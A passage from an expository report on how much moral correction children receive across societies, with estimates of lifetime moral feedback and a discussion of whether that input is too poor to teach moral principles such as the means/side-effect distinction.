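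That figure is for skills such as foraging, not morals. But if Hadza children object to being wronged as readily as the California preschoolers did, a boy who takes another child's berries will probably hear a complaint, even if his parents say nothing.

### Less than a minute of speech an hour

The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who farm, fish and hunt, say very little to young children. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, used records from observers who visited clusters of houses in six villages and noted every half hour what each person was doing. Someone was talking one-on-one to an infant under a year old in only 18 of 1,546 observations, or 0.7 minutes per daylight hour. One-on-one speech to children stayed below a minute an hour until age 4, while other people present at the same times were spoken to for about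 4 minutes an hour. Between ages 4 and 8, the figure for children rose to about 2 minutes.

Older studies estimated that caregivers talked to infants for 6 minutes an hour among the !Kung (hunter-gatherers in southern Africa), 6 in working-class Boston families and 10 in middle-class ones. These estimates are probably too high, because researchers counted a whole five-second interval if the caregiver made any sound during it. The Tsimane figure may be too low, because observers recorded at most two activities per person and didn't count speech to a group. The !Kung result also shows that some foragers talk to infants as much as some city dwellers do.

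A child who hears only 0.7 minutes (42 seconds) of speech an hour could still be corrected often. If a "no" or "leave him alone" takes two seconds, the ten or so corrections an hour that Dahl counted would take about half that time, and the moral ones only a second or two. Adults can also correct a child with a look or by taking a stick away. Cristia and colleagues didn't record what anyone said, so their data can't show whether Tsimane adults corrected infants often or almost never. But so little speech mostly rules out long conversations about why something was wrong.

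Tsimane children can still listen to other people. In *Language Input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Stieglitz and Cristia (2018) had 25 children under 6 wear recorders for a day and found that they overheard much more speech than was addressed to them. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) later analysed day-long recordings, and their estimate of total input was four times as high when they included overlapping, background and non-linguistic sounds as when they counted only near and clear speech. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that children in three other small-scale societies, in Peru, Mexico and Papua New Guinea, heard 3 to 4 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour and 16 to 36 minutes of surrounding talk.

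Some of that talk is presumably gossip about who was stingy or who started a fight. If 4.7% of it had moral content, as in Atari and colleagues' recordings of Americans, a child would overhear roughly one or two minutes of moral talk an hour. Nobody has checked whether the American share applies in these villages or how much moral talk a toddler understands.

### Shame in Taipei, funny stories in Chicago

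Families in Taipei are at the other extreme and put a lot of effort into explicit moral teaching. Fung and Chen (2001), in *Across Time and Beyond Skin*, extended Fung's (1999) study of how Taiwanese parents use shame. They filmed seven middle-class families at home when the child was between 2½ and 4 years old. In 108 hours, they identified 338 events in which somebody tried to make the child feel ashamed, or 3.1 an hour. The rate for individual children ranged from 1.3 to 5.2.

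Caregivers told children that they had made their mother lose face, that nobody would want to be their friend, or that even their baby brother knew better. In almost half of the episodes, they invoked somebody else to judge the child. More than a third of the time, that person was the researcher herself ("Auntie is laughing at you"), so the filming probably provoked some of the shaming it recorded.

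Caregivers could shame a child many times for the same misdeed. In 21% of the events, the caregiver brought up a past misdeed when the child hadn't just done anything wrong. A third of all events linked several episodes. In one of these, which lasted less than four minutes, a boy called Didi was in trouble for not going to the toilet, hitting his sister in the face with a ball days earlier, crying too much and using dirty words. Caregivers sometimes brought up things from almost three years earlier, when the child was a baby. An observer who counted only responses to what a child had just done would miss these reminders.

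The Taiwanese rate of 3.1 an hour and Dahl's American rate of 0.67 measure different things, so they don't show that Taiwanese children get almost five times as much moral feedback. Dahl's figure covers only harm to others, whereas Fung and Chen didn't sort events by type of rule, and only one of Didi's four misdeeds clearly hurt somebody. Fung and Chen also left out corrections that involved no shaming, such as reasoning, bargaining and distraction. The true moral rate could therefore be lower or higher than 3.1. These families may also draw the boundary between moral and other rules differently, because a child who hears that his crying made his mother lose face learns that it affected another person.

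Miller, Fung and Mintz (1996) made a more direct comparison in *Self-Construction Through Narrative Practices*. They recorded nine 2½-year-olds in Taipei and nine in a mostly Irish-Catholic neighborhood of Chicago for four hours each, and studied the stories that families told about the child's past. In both cities, most of the stories that families told with the child didn't mention a rule. But Taipei families were much more likely to bring up the child's misdeeds, and all of the longest stories they told with the child were about a misdeed.

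Miller and colleagues found only one Chicago story centered on a child's wrongdoing. Two-year-old Mollie had scratched the dining-room wall with a key and then blamed her sister. Her mother told the story as a joke about how badly Mollie lied. In the most similar Taipei story, a girl called Angu had scribbled on her aunt's wall and then phoned her mother to complain that her aunt had mistreated her. The aunt spent several minutes pressing Angu to confess, and shamed her for the phone call. Angu isn't typical even of Taipei, since she seems to be the girl with the highest rate of shaming in Fung and Chen's study.

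Miller, Sandel and colleagues again found in *Narrating Transgressions in Longwood* (2001) that the Chicago families played down young children's misdeeds in stories or left them out. *Looking to the past to see the future* (2025) examined what mothers and their 3-year-olds said about the future after sharing memories. Chinese and Chinese American pairs talked more about moral standards and proper behavior than European American pairs did, especially after discussing something unpleasant.

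But the Chicago parents weren't permissive. They stepped in promptly when a child misbehaved, gave time-outs for hitting and biting, and explained that hitting hurts. They didn't bring the misbehavior up again later. So families in the two cities clearly differ in how long they keep bringing up a misdeed, but the stories don't show which children were corrected more at the time.

### What the comparison can test

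None of these societies has been shown to give its children little moral feedback. Researchers have hourly counts of disapproval only for the Aka and the Taipei families, and those counts measure different things. Among the Tsimane, they have counted speech but not correction. Miller and colleagues recorded stories but gave no hourly rate for stories about misbehavior. The evidence on the Inuit, and on most of the communities in Lancy's survey, is only descriptive.

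The argument also needs evidence about how the children turn out. Scaff and colleagues faced the same problem with language. If Tsimane children hear little speech from adults but aren't delayed in learning to talk, then a little speech must be enough. In 2018, the researchers still had to find out whether the children were delayed. Moral development is harder to compare, because no agreed test of decency means the same thing in Taipei and in an Aka camp. Sharing food is the best candidate, and the Aka do extremely well on it.

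Another possible explanation for that result is that Aka generosity depends partly on feedback that continues throughout life. An Aka camp has 25 to 35 people, who eat together and can see what everybody brings home, so an adult who kept a whole antelope would face the others' displeasure the same evening. If such feedback helps keep adults generous, even a full count of the feedback Aka children receive would leave out part of the cause.

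## Adding up a childhood's moral feedback

A child in the United States probably receives tens of thousands of moral corrections between birth and age 18, but most of them repeat a rule the child has already heard. This is a rough estimate based on counts from homes and classrooms, mostly in the United States, because no researcher has followed a child for all 18 years and counted every correction.

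### From an hour to a year

The estimate multiplies three numbers for each year of the child's life and each source of feedback, then adds up the results:

Total = sum of (events per hour × hours per year × share that is moral)

The toddlers in Dahl's study, for example, received 10.3 corrections an hour, of which 6.4% were moral, or about 0.67 moral corrections an hour.

Hart and Risley assumed that a young child is awake for 14 hours a day. They rounded this to 100 hours a week, or 5,200 a year, and multiplied it by their hourly averages. By this method, a working-class child who hears 7 prohibitions an hour would hear about 36,000 a year.

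Over 5,200 hours a year, Dahl's rate comes to about 3,500 moral corrections from parents, and Isarowong's rate of 2.24 an hour comes to about 11,600. A middle rate of 1.2 an hour, slightly above Dahl's rate when it includes property disputes, comes to about 6,200.

This method treats every waking hour like the ones researchers recorded, when a parent was at home and the child usually had company. A toddler who is awake for 100 hours a week and at nursery for 35 of them spends at most 65 with a parent, so the yearly figures are probably too high for many children.

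### Parents' corrections up to age 18

The estimate for parents rests on three assumptions:

- Parents give no moral corrections before the first birthday. This is slightly too low, since Holden, Gower and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Time for “Time-In”?*, report that discipline increases steadily over the first year and that most parents have started by the end of it.
- From the first birthday to the sixth, parents correct the child at the toddler rate.
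- From the sixth birthday to the eighteenth, they correct the child a fifth as often. This would be right for a child who spends half as much time with her parents as a toddler does and gets two fifths as many corrections an hour.

The total is about 26,000 moral corrections at Dahl's rate, 46,000 at the middle rate and 86,000 at Isarowong's. The drop to a fifth is a guess, so the table shows how the total changes with other guesses.

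| Parents' moral corrections after age 6 | At 0.67 an hour | At 1.2 an hour | At 2.24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 17,000 | 31,000 | 58,000 |
| Fall to a fifth | 26,000 | 46,000 | 86,000 |
| Fall to half | 38,000 | 69,000 | 128,000 |
| Stay the same | 59,000 | 106,000 | 198,000 |

The top and bottom rows are hard to believe. At the middle rate, a 17-year-old would hear about 17 moral corrections a day from her parents if nothing changed after age 6. A fifth of the toddler rate would still be about 3.4 a day, which is plausible for a seven-year-old who fights with his brother but seems too many for most teenagers.

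A little evidence suggests that correction doesn't drop sharply as soon as the toddler years end. In a master's thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia, *Lapse ja lapsevanema vaheliste konfliktide sagedus, lahendusviisid ja seos kõne arenguga*, Kokmann (2026) used whole-day audio recordings of six children at about age 3 and again at about age 4. The children had 3.61 conflicts an hour with their parents at 3 and 3.34 at 4. A real decline could easily go undetected in such a small sample, and Kokmann cites an earlier study in which conflicts over tidying up became less frequent after 30 months.

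### Teachers and other children

Teachers add little to the total. Tan and Demszky's data on mathematics lessons suggest that the average pupil receives one moral reprimand every 6 to 25 lessons. If we assume 1,000 hours of 45-minute lessons a year for 12 years, and the same rate in every subject and at every age, a pupil would receive between about 600 and 2,700 moral reprimands, with a middle value of about 1,300. Including reprimands on the playground would raise all three figures, but nobody has counted those in the same way.

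Other children probably add more. Suppose a child spends two hours a day with siblings or playmates from age 2 to 12, which is about 7,300 hours. The low estimate counts only physical attacks. Martin's observers recorded about 1.2 an hour between siblings. If victims objected to them as often as the California preschoolers objected to moral offenses, the attacker would hear about one objection an hour, or 7,000 in total.

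The middle and high estimates count disputes instead, and assume that the child is in the wrong in half of them and hears one objection in each of those. The middle estimate uses the rate recorded for older siblings, 3.5 disputes an hour, which gives 13,000 objections. The high estimate uses the rate for younger siblings, 7.65 an hour, which gives 28,000. An only child who plays mostly with easygoing friends would hear far fewer.

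### Three totals

The top row of this table adds up the moral feedback from parents, teachers and other children. The other rows include feedback about things like spilled milk and spelling.

| Up to age 18 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral correction addressed to the child | 34,000 | 60,000 | 117,000 |
| All correction and praise addressed to the child | 640,000 | 780,000 | 1.5 million |
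| All of that plus what the child overhears | 1.2 million | 2.3 million | 5.1 million |

The middle row of the table uses Hart and Risley's encouragements and prohibitions, which together came to 16 an hour in families on welfare, 19 in working-class families and 37 in professional families. If both become rarer with age as moral correction does, parents in these three groups give about 620,000, 730,000 and 1.4 million in total. Teachers add between 20,000 and 60,000, assuming they approve or disapprove 0.7 to 2.1 times a minute, spread equally among 25 pupils. For other children, the row includes the same number of objections as before but no praise, because nobody has a usable count of how often children praise each other.

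The bottom row adds the feedback that teachers give to the other 24 pupils, which comes to between 480,000 and 1.4 million remarks. It also adds parents' feedback to a sibling. The low value is for a child with no sibling, the middle value for one who overhears half as much parental feedback as she receives, and the high value for one who overhears as much as she receives. Finally, the row adds remarks in ordinary talk that evaluate people's conduct, at 2,600, 9,000 or 45,000 a year for 17 years. A few of these will be about the child herself, so the row includes them twice.

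The bottom row is by far the least reliable, because it assumes that every pupil listens to everything the teacher says to anyone. It also leaves out television and everything the child learns by watching people.

The top row leaves out moral praise. If 6% of the encouragement Hart and Risley counted was for treating others well (a guess, since nobody has measured the share), parents would add 12,000, 28,000 or 74,000 instances of moral praise. The child would then receive between 46,000 and 190,000 pieces of moral feedback, with a middle value of 88,000.

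### What changes the estimate most

The choice of counting unit affects the total more than anything else. Isarowong divided the 1,895 messages into 12,681 single acts, such as a command, a reason or a tug on the arm. That is nearly seven acts per message. If moral messages contain as many acts as other messages, parents' 46,000 moral corrections amount to about 310,000 acts.

A stricter definition lowers the estimate. Dahl's observers also logged situations in which a mother stepped in before the child had finished doing anything wrong. Only 33% of moral situations involved at least one completed act before the mother stepped in. Counting only responses to completed acts would therefore reduce the 46,000 to about 15,000, a twentieth of the number of single acts.

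The unit being counted can be arbitrary. Kokmann counted a new conflict if a parent and child fell silent for more than 30 seconds and then resumed the same argument. Under this rule, an argument counts as two conflicts instead of one if the boy sulks for a minute before he starts complaining again.

Once we have chosen a unit, two other uncertainties are about equally large. Isarowong's hourly rate of moral correction is 3.4 times Dahl's. Assuming that correction continues at the toddler rate after age 6, rather than stopping, also multiplies the total by 3.4. Good counts of moral correction exist only for the second and third years of life. At the middle rate, those two years account for about 12,000 of the 46,000 corrections from parents, and the other 34,000 depend on what we assume about later years.

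Better data on teachers would hardly change the top row. Even if teachers gave five times as many moral reprimands as the middle estimate assumes, the total would rise only from 60,000 to about 65,000. Recordings of 5- to 12-year-olds at home would improve the estimate much more.

These are also averages, and individual children could be far from them. A placid only child might receive a few thousand instances of moral feedback by adulthood, while a child who hits his brother every afternoon could easily exceed the high estimate.

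### Short visits and whole days

A short recording can be very misleading if researchers choose a time of day when conflict is likely. CBS News describes a 2008 study in which Deborah Laible and colleagues observed mothers and toddlers at such times. They clashed 20 to 25 times an hour on average, and between 4 and 55 times in individual families. Multiplying that average by 5,200 hours would give more than 100,000 conflicts a year.

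Kokmann's recordings, which ran from waking until bedtime, give a much lower figure. The 3-year-olds averaged 46.7 conflicts a day with their parents, or about 17,000 a year if every day were the same, and the 4-year-olds averaged 33.8 a day. Even these daily figures are probably above the yearly average, because the children attended nursery and Kokmann chose days that they spent mostly with a parent.

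Dahl's home visits seem to overstate conflict less than Laible's. Excluding situations in which the toddler stopped at once, Dahl's rate is about 5.7 conflicts an hour, compared with Kokmann's 3.6 at age 3. Some of that gap could reflect the children's ages, or silent defiance that an audio recorder misses. If the whole gap arose because home visits are livelier than ordinary hours, the estimate of 46,000 moral corrections by parents should be about 29,000. The true total could therefore be lower than the low column in the table of totals.

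Asking parents doesn't solve the problem, as Holden's audio recordings of spanking showed. Scientific American's *Parents Who Support Corporal Punishment Do It a Lot* gives a median of 18 spankings a week in the recordings, compared with 18 a year in parents' own reports. The recorded mothers yelled at their children more often than most, but that is unlikely to explain a 52-fold difference.

Questionnaires about milder discipline are no more reliable. The mothers of 3- to 5-year-olds in Holden and colleagues' study said they used six kinds of discipline, from negotiating to spanking, about 37 times a week. The 3-year-olds in Kokmann's study had more conflicts than that in a single day. The mothers then kept a diary for two weeks and recorded only about 11 uses a week, but when asked to recall the same two weeks, they again said about 37. The diary's highest option for each method was "two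 or more" uses a day, so it may have missed some.

### Other published estimates

Hart and Risley extrapolated to the first four years of life. They published the four-year results as differences, such as 560,000 more encouragements than prohibitions in professional families, but we can recover the totals by multiplying their yearly figures by four:

| First four years | Encouragements | Prohibitions |
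|---|---|---|
| Professional families | 664,000 | 104,000 |
| Working-class families | 248,000 | 144,000 |
| Families on welfare | 104,000 | 228,000 |

The total for prohibitions is probably too high, because Hart and Risley applied an average rate from older babies and toddlers to the whole period from birth, and parents have few reasons to say "no" to a two-month-old. The totals also don't show how much of the feedback was moral. If the moral share was the same as Dahl found, about 7,000 to 15,000 of the prohibitions would be moral, compared with 14,000 over four years at Dahl's hourly rate.

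Hart and Risley acknowledged that their estimates were rough but were confident that their word totals weren't off by a factor of ten. An estimate of moral corrections deserves less confidence, since changing the counting unit alone can change it by nearly a factor of ten.

People often support Hoffman's theory with a figure of 50 discipline encounters a day between the ages of 2 and 10. That comes to about 18,000 a year, or 146,000 over eight years. The daily figure is close to Kokmann's count for 3-year-olds, but Kokmann's average was more than a quarter lower at age 4. If the share of moral encounters matched Dahl's, about 9,000 of the 146,000 would be moral. This report's estimate for the same ages is about 17,000 even at Dahl's rate, mainly because it assumes that correction continues throughout a 14-hour day.

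### Thousands of corrections, a few dozen rules

A child who receives 60,000 moral corrections hears many of the same rules repeatedly. Dahl asked mothers how important it was that their toddler follow ten everyday rules, only two of which were moral: not being rough with other children and not biting Mom or Dad. A parent who gives a toddler 3,500 moral corrections a year must be repeating a handful of rules.

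Parents in Isarowong's study also seem to have repeated themselves a lot. Reminders were the most common of the 14 kinds of act parents used to teach or steer their children, and they grew from 22% of those acts when the children were 12 months old to 46% at 36 months.

Older children have more rules to learn, such as not lying, not cheating and keeping promises. If a child learns 30 moral rules while growing up, 60,000 corrections would average 2,000 per rule, but the real distribution must be very uneven. A boy might hear "don't hit" thousands of times and be told only once not to read his sister's diary.

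One rule can involve several lessons, because a correction can teach a child how far a familiar rule extends. The boy may learn that he mustn't hit even when his sister started it, that the rule also applies at his grandmother's house, and that wrestling with his father doesn't count. If each of the 30 rules has ten such details, the child has 300 lessons to learn. The figures of 30 and ten are invented, but even if the true number of lessons were ten times as high, the child would still receive an average of 20 corrections for each one.

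Children therefore receive many moral corrections, though people who say they get few moral signals may be right in the sense that those corrections teach few different things. The repetition could still be necessary. The toddlers in Dahl's study failed to stop at once in 41% of moral situations. A child who has heard "don't hit" 500 times probably knows the rule, but another correction may give him a reason to follow it, or may just stop him from hitting his sister that time.

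## The argument that children's moral input is too poor to learn from

A child may hear "don't hit" thousands of times, but hardly any child hears that it is worse to hurt somebody as a means to an end than as a side effect. Yet most adults judge that way. In an example from Cushman and Young (2011), people think it worse to bomb civilians to break an enemy's will than to bomb a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people are born with the principle behind such judgments, since nobody teaches it.

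This is a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, meaning an argument that part of what a learner knows is innate because the learner's input (the "stimulus") could not have taught it. The kind of input matters as well as the amount. A child could receive 60,000 moral corrections and still have no evidence about means and side effects if they were all reminders not to hit.

### Grammar that nobody corrects

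Noam Chomsky made the argument famous in linguistics. English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they can't shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, use this example and write that young children never make the mistake, although nobody has taught them the rule. The argument runs as follows:

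1. Children know a certain rule of grammar.
2. Other rules also fit the sentences they have heard. To pick the right one by general learning alone, they would need a particular kind of evidence, such as correction when they get it wrong.
3. They don't get that evidence.
4. So they must start life with something that rules out the alternatives.

People often support the third step with a 1970 study in which Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined transcripts of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. The parents approved or disapproved mainly according to whether a statement was true, not whether it was grammatical. Eve's mother agreed when Eve said of her "he a girl", but Sarah's mother objected when Sarah called a lighthouse a farmhouse in a grammatical sentence.

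Linguists still argue about whether the third step is true. Parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in its correct form, which may work as a correction. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz examined the standard examples of rules that children supposedly couldn't have learned, and concluded that nobody had properly established any of them. To establish one, a nativist (someone who thinks the knowledge is innate) has to specify the missing evidence and show that children don't hear it.

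### Three versions for morality

The philosopher Susan Dwyer applied the argument to morality in 1999. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, a critique of moral nativism, summarises Dwyer's version, which we can set out in the same way:

1. Children begin to treat moral and conventional rules differently between the ages of 2 and 3.
2. To learn the difference from experience, they would need somebody to explain it, or to punish them for breaking only one kind of rule.
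3. Parents don't explain the difference, and they punish children for breaking both kinds.
4. Parenting styles also vary a great deal, yet children all over the world come to make the distinction.
5. So children have an innate capacity to make it.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, bases his argument on evidence from adults. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), he, Sorrentino and Spelke asked 125 adults in three experiments whether various acts were permissible. The adults largely agreed in their judgments but not in the principles they gave to justify them, and they consistently failed to state the principles that fitted their own judgments. Mikhail and colleagues reason that adults can't explicitly teach children a principle they don't know they have, and propose that it comes from an innate faculty. In *Chomsky and Moral Philosophy* (2016), Mikhail describes moral knowledge as marked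 by "a profound poverty of the stimulus".

That reasoning has a gap, because people learn many things that nobody could put into words for them. Children pick up their parents' accent, for example, though few parents could describe where they put their tongue to make a vowel. So Mikhail also needs to show that children couldn't have worked out the principle from examples.

Marc Hauser, a psychologist who did much to popularise the idea of a moral grammar, was more cautious. He and his colleagues list as an open question whether children's surroundings give them enough information to construct one. They add that the analogy with language would be stronger if children judged fairness and harm without any prior instruction or chance to watch others.

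### How the proposed moral grammar works

Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously break an act down into parts before they judge it. Mikhail and colleagues draw this breakdown as an "act tree", which shows how one thing a person does leads to another.

Suppose Denise is a passenger on a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Someone judging her act would, on Mikhail's account, go through roughly these steps:

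1. **Put the events in causal order.** Denise throws the switch and the trolley turns. The five people survive, and the trolley hits the person on the side track.
2. **Sort the effects into good and bad.** Five people surviving is good. Hitting someone with a trolley is bad, and is also a case of battery (roughly, harmful contact that the victim hasn't agreed to).
3. **Work out what Denise is trying to do.** The story doesn't mention her intentions, so the person judging has to supply them. If she wants to save the five, then saving them is her end and turning the trolley is her means. The death is a side effect, because her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.
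4. **Apply the rules.** Killing and battery are normally forbidden. The principle of double effect makes an exception if the harm is neither the end nor a means to it, the good outweighs the harm, and no better option is available. Denise's act meets these conditions, so it is permissible.

Now suppose Frank is on a footbridge over the track and can save the five only by shoving a large man in front of the trolley. Again, one person dies and five live. But Frank needs the man's body to stop the trolley, so hitting him is a means of saving the five, and the exception doesn't apply.

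Neither the rule "never kill" nor the rule "save as many people as possible" would distinguish these two cases. If children judge them differently, they must be considering more than who gets hurt.

### Adults' judgments about trolleys

Mikhail (2023) reports an early experiment in which 40 people judged the switch and footbridge cases very differently. Hauser and colleagues then put similar cases to about 5,000 people on a website. In the switch case, 89% thought it was permissible for Denise to turn the trolley, while 11% thought it was permissible for Frank to shove the man in the footbridge case. When the researchers compared people by nationality, religion, age, education, ethnicity and sex, the gap was statistically significant in every group large enough to test except the 16 people from Ireland, where it narrowly missed significance.

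However, Frank also pushes his victim by hand, while Denise only throws a switch. Hauser and colleagues therefore added two cases designed to differ only in whether the death is a means or a side effect. Ned can turn the trolley onto a side track where it will hit a heavy man, whose body will slow it down. Oscar can turn it onto a side track where it will hit a heavy object that has a man standing in front of it. Of the people asked, 55% said Ned's act was permissible and 72% said Oscar's was.

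That gap of 17 percentage points is much smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank, so most of the larger gap must come from something else, perhaps the physical push. More than half of the people who judged Ned accepted killing a man as a means, but almost no English speaker accepts "Him loves her". If people have an innate rule against harm as a means, it constrains them much less than grammar does.

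Few people could explain their judgments. The researchers counted any real difference between the two stories as enough, yet only 30% of people gave a sufficient reason for the Denise and Frank stories, and 13% for the Ned and Oscar stories.

Most of the 5,000 came from English-speaking countries, and Hauser and colleagues didn't test the smaller gap within any single nationality. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) later analysed the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, more people approved of the switch than of a case like Ned's, and the fewest approved of pushing the man, although approval rates for each case varied substantially between countries. The shared order is good evidence that people in very different societies judge these cases in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether they were born with that tendency.

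### Children's judgments about trolleys

Preschoolers' answers look much like adults'. For *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* (2010), Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian tested 207 preschoolers and 28 adults, acting out the dilemmas with Lego. According to *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, 87% of the children favoured throwing the switch and 27% favoured pushing the man, compared with 91% and 31% of the adults.

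This is striking in children who can barely have thought about such choices before. But the footbridge case has the same flaw with children as with adults, because a child who has often heard "we don't push" could object to pushing without any idea of the difference between means and side effects. *Preschoolers Use the Means Principle in Their Moral Judgments* (2022) reports that preschoolers do use the distinction itself, which is closer to the evidence nativists need.

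Young children can also do some of the analysis that a moral grammar would require. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018), in *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, showed puppet shows to 195 children aged 3 and 4. Some puppets tried but failed to help another puppet, and others tried but failed to hinder it. The children judged the puppets that meant well to be nicer, whatever the outcome.

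Studies of older children don't all agree. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* describes research in which 5- to 8-year-olds judged similar dilemmas much as adults do. *Moral dilemmas in females* found girls more willing than women to sacrifice one person to save several. We wouldn't expect this difference if the principles were fully in place by age 4, unless something else changes with age.

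*Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* found that preschoolers' answers to five trolley dilemmas agreed with those of their own mothers. This result is consistent with both sides of the debate, because mothers and children might share innate principles or the children might have learned their mothers' attitudes. Testing whether children agree more with their own mother than with other children's mothers could help distinguish these explanations, though even that difference could partly reflect shared genes.

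Infants have had little input of any kind, so a moral preference in them could be evidence that some moral knowledge is innate. Earlier experiments had suggested that babies prefer a puppet that helps to one that hinders. But in a replication by 37 laboratories, published by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues in 2025, about 49% of 567 infants chose the helper, no more than chance would produce. The result removes what had looked like support for a moral grammar in infancy, but it doesn't refute the idea, because such a grammar could take years to mature.

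### When children tell moral rules from conventions

Elliot Turiel and other psychologists test whether children make this distinction by asking about typical offences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* gives the examples of hitting another child and wearing pyjamas to school. An experimenter might ask how bad each is, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if the child went to a different school. Children typically answer that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine.

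Judith Smetana and Judith Braeges (1990) studied when this begins. Children of about 26 months didn't distinguish the two kinds of offence. By 34 months, they were more likely to think that moral offences would be wrong elsewhere too, and by 42 months they also distinguished the two kinds in other ways, such as by seriousness. So Dwyer is right that the distinction appears early, although by then the children have had two or three years of experience.

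The distinction between moral and conventional rules may also be less tidy than these experiments suggest. Prinz points out that taking the last cookie without offering to share is a minor moral offence, while going to work naked is a serious breach of convention. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked adults about less childish offences, such as whipping a sailor as punishment. Many people thought it mattered when the whipping took place or whether the authorities allowed it, even though it hurt the victim just as much. If adults don't treat harm as wrong everywhere, there is less knowledge for an innate faculty to explain.

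### Prinz's reply to Dwyer

Prinz accepts for the sake of argument that the distinction is real, but denies that the input is too poor to teach it. Parents respond differently to the two kinds of offence, and children can copy the reasons they hear. Other children may laugh at a boy who wears pyjamas to school, but they get angry with one who starts fights. Prinz also describes a party where parents scolded four children of about 18 months for hurting each other but never got angry about bad manners.

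The counts from homes and preschools mostly support Prinz. At Dahl's rate, a child would receive about 7,000 moral corrections between her first and third birthdays, and roughly 1,800 of them would include an explanation that mentioned harm. Even a quarter of that would be plenty. The preschoolers whom Nucci and Turiel observed objected to many moral offences but almost no breaches of convention, so a child could learn a lot about the difference between the two just from who complains.

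Prinz seems to overstate how much children can learn from adults' anger. Nucci and Turiel found that preschool teachers reacted equally strongly to both kinds of offence, but that the teachers' words and the victims' reactions differed. Dwyer's third step is therefore true, but it leaves out most of the useful evidence.

Dwyer could answer that children still have to generalize. A girl may learn from experience that bullying is wrong, but not that axe murder or embezzlement is. Prinz replies that adults tell children not to harm others, and that this rule covers new cases. The rule works well for axe murder but less well for embezzlement, where the victim may never notice. However, a 4-year-old probably doesn't know that embezzlement is wrong until somebody explains it. Prinz challenges nativists to find a moral inference that children make without enough instruction, and knew of none in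 2007. The best candidate since then is preschoolers' judgments about trolley problems.

Nobody could ethically raise a child without moral guidance as an experiment. Prinz discusses the nearest historical case, a boy of about 12 who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. Jean Itard, the doctor who took charge of him and named him Victor, once punished him for no reason after two hours of good work. Victor, who normally submitted to punishment, fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof that Victor had a sense of justice. But by then Itard had long been punishing Victor for stealing and rewarding him for his lessons, so Victor may have learned what to expect, or may just have been furious at not getting his usual praise.

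### Organised surroundings and ordinary emotions

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Moral nativism* (2010) that adults help children develop morally by organising the surroundings they learn in. Adults can do this without giving lessons, as when Aka caregivers send an infant across the camp with food for somebody else. Sterelny accepts that people reliably develop the ability to think in terms of norms, and that this ability is probably an evolutionary adaptation. But Sterelny rejects the specialised moral faculty that Mikhail and Hauser propose, and the claim that children's moral input is too poor for them to learn from without one.

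Adults can give children evidence about a moral principle without being able to state it. For example, a father may get angrier when his son shoves a friend off a swing to get a turn than when the boy knocks the friend over while running past. His reactions give his son evidence about the distinction between means and side effects, even if the father has never heard of it. This weakens a reply that a nativist could make, that adults can hardly organise a child's surroundings to teach a principle they can't state.

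The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that emotions and a general ability to learn rules could lead children to distinguish moral rules from conventions without innate moral principles. On this view, children learn that hitting and wearing pyjamas to school are both against the rules, but the rule against hitting seems to be more than a local custom because seeing someone cry upsets them. In Nichols's experiments, people treated disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting in a glass of water before drinking it, more like moral offences than like other bad manners. This suggests that a strong feeling can make a convention seem moral even if nobody gets hurt.

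A review of Nichols's book from IEET, a think tank, mentions as further evidence that psychopaths, who lack some normal emotions, don't distinguish moral rules from conventions as other people do. Prinz uses the same finding to argue that psychopaths have an emotional deficit that affects their moral judgment, rather than a broken moral faculty.

Hauser and colleagues have a good reply in trolley cases. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, an unemotional act, and one man dies either way, so a simple difference in how upsetting the acts are can't easily explain why more people approve of Oscar's. Emotion may therefore explain how people distinguish moral from conventional rules better than how they distinguish means from side effects. Nichols's view also still treats a good deal as innate, since a child who felt nothing when others cried would need some other way to learn why hitting is different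 from breaking a convention.

### Children who learn different distinctions

Some of the supposedly universal distinctions vary even between neighbouring communities. In *Should more be saved?*, Michelin, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010) asked 104 children and 86 adults whether it was better to save five people by a method that involved physical contact with a victim, or three people by a method that didn't. Either method would harm one person. Children who spoke only Italian didn't prefer saving five until they were 6, whereas children from a Slovenian-Italian background already preferred it at 4 and 5. Slovenian-Italian adults were also more willing to use contact than adults who spoke only Italian.

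Hauser and colleagues answer findings like this by comparing moral principles with grammar. In Chomsky's theory, all languages share certain principles, but each language sets a few options in its own way. Cultures might likewise share a rule against harm but differ in the exceptions they allow. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless its supporters specify the options in advance.

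It also undermines the argument from poor input. If children in the two communities already differ at age 4 or 5, and the cause is cultural, they must have learned the difference from the people around them. Presumably nobody told them how much physical contact matters when saving lives. So children can apparently learn a subtle distinction from their input without an adult explaining it, perhaps with help from an innate principle that doesn't settle the importance of contact.

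### Looking for evidence about means and side effects

Children receive ample moral input, and it is the right kind to teach them the difference between moral rules, such as not hitting, and conventions, such as when to wear pyjamas. But they almost certainly hear few explicit statements about the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect, since adults who can't identify this principle when a researcher asks them are unlikely to explain it to a toddler.

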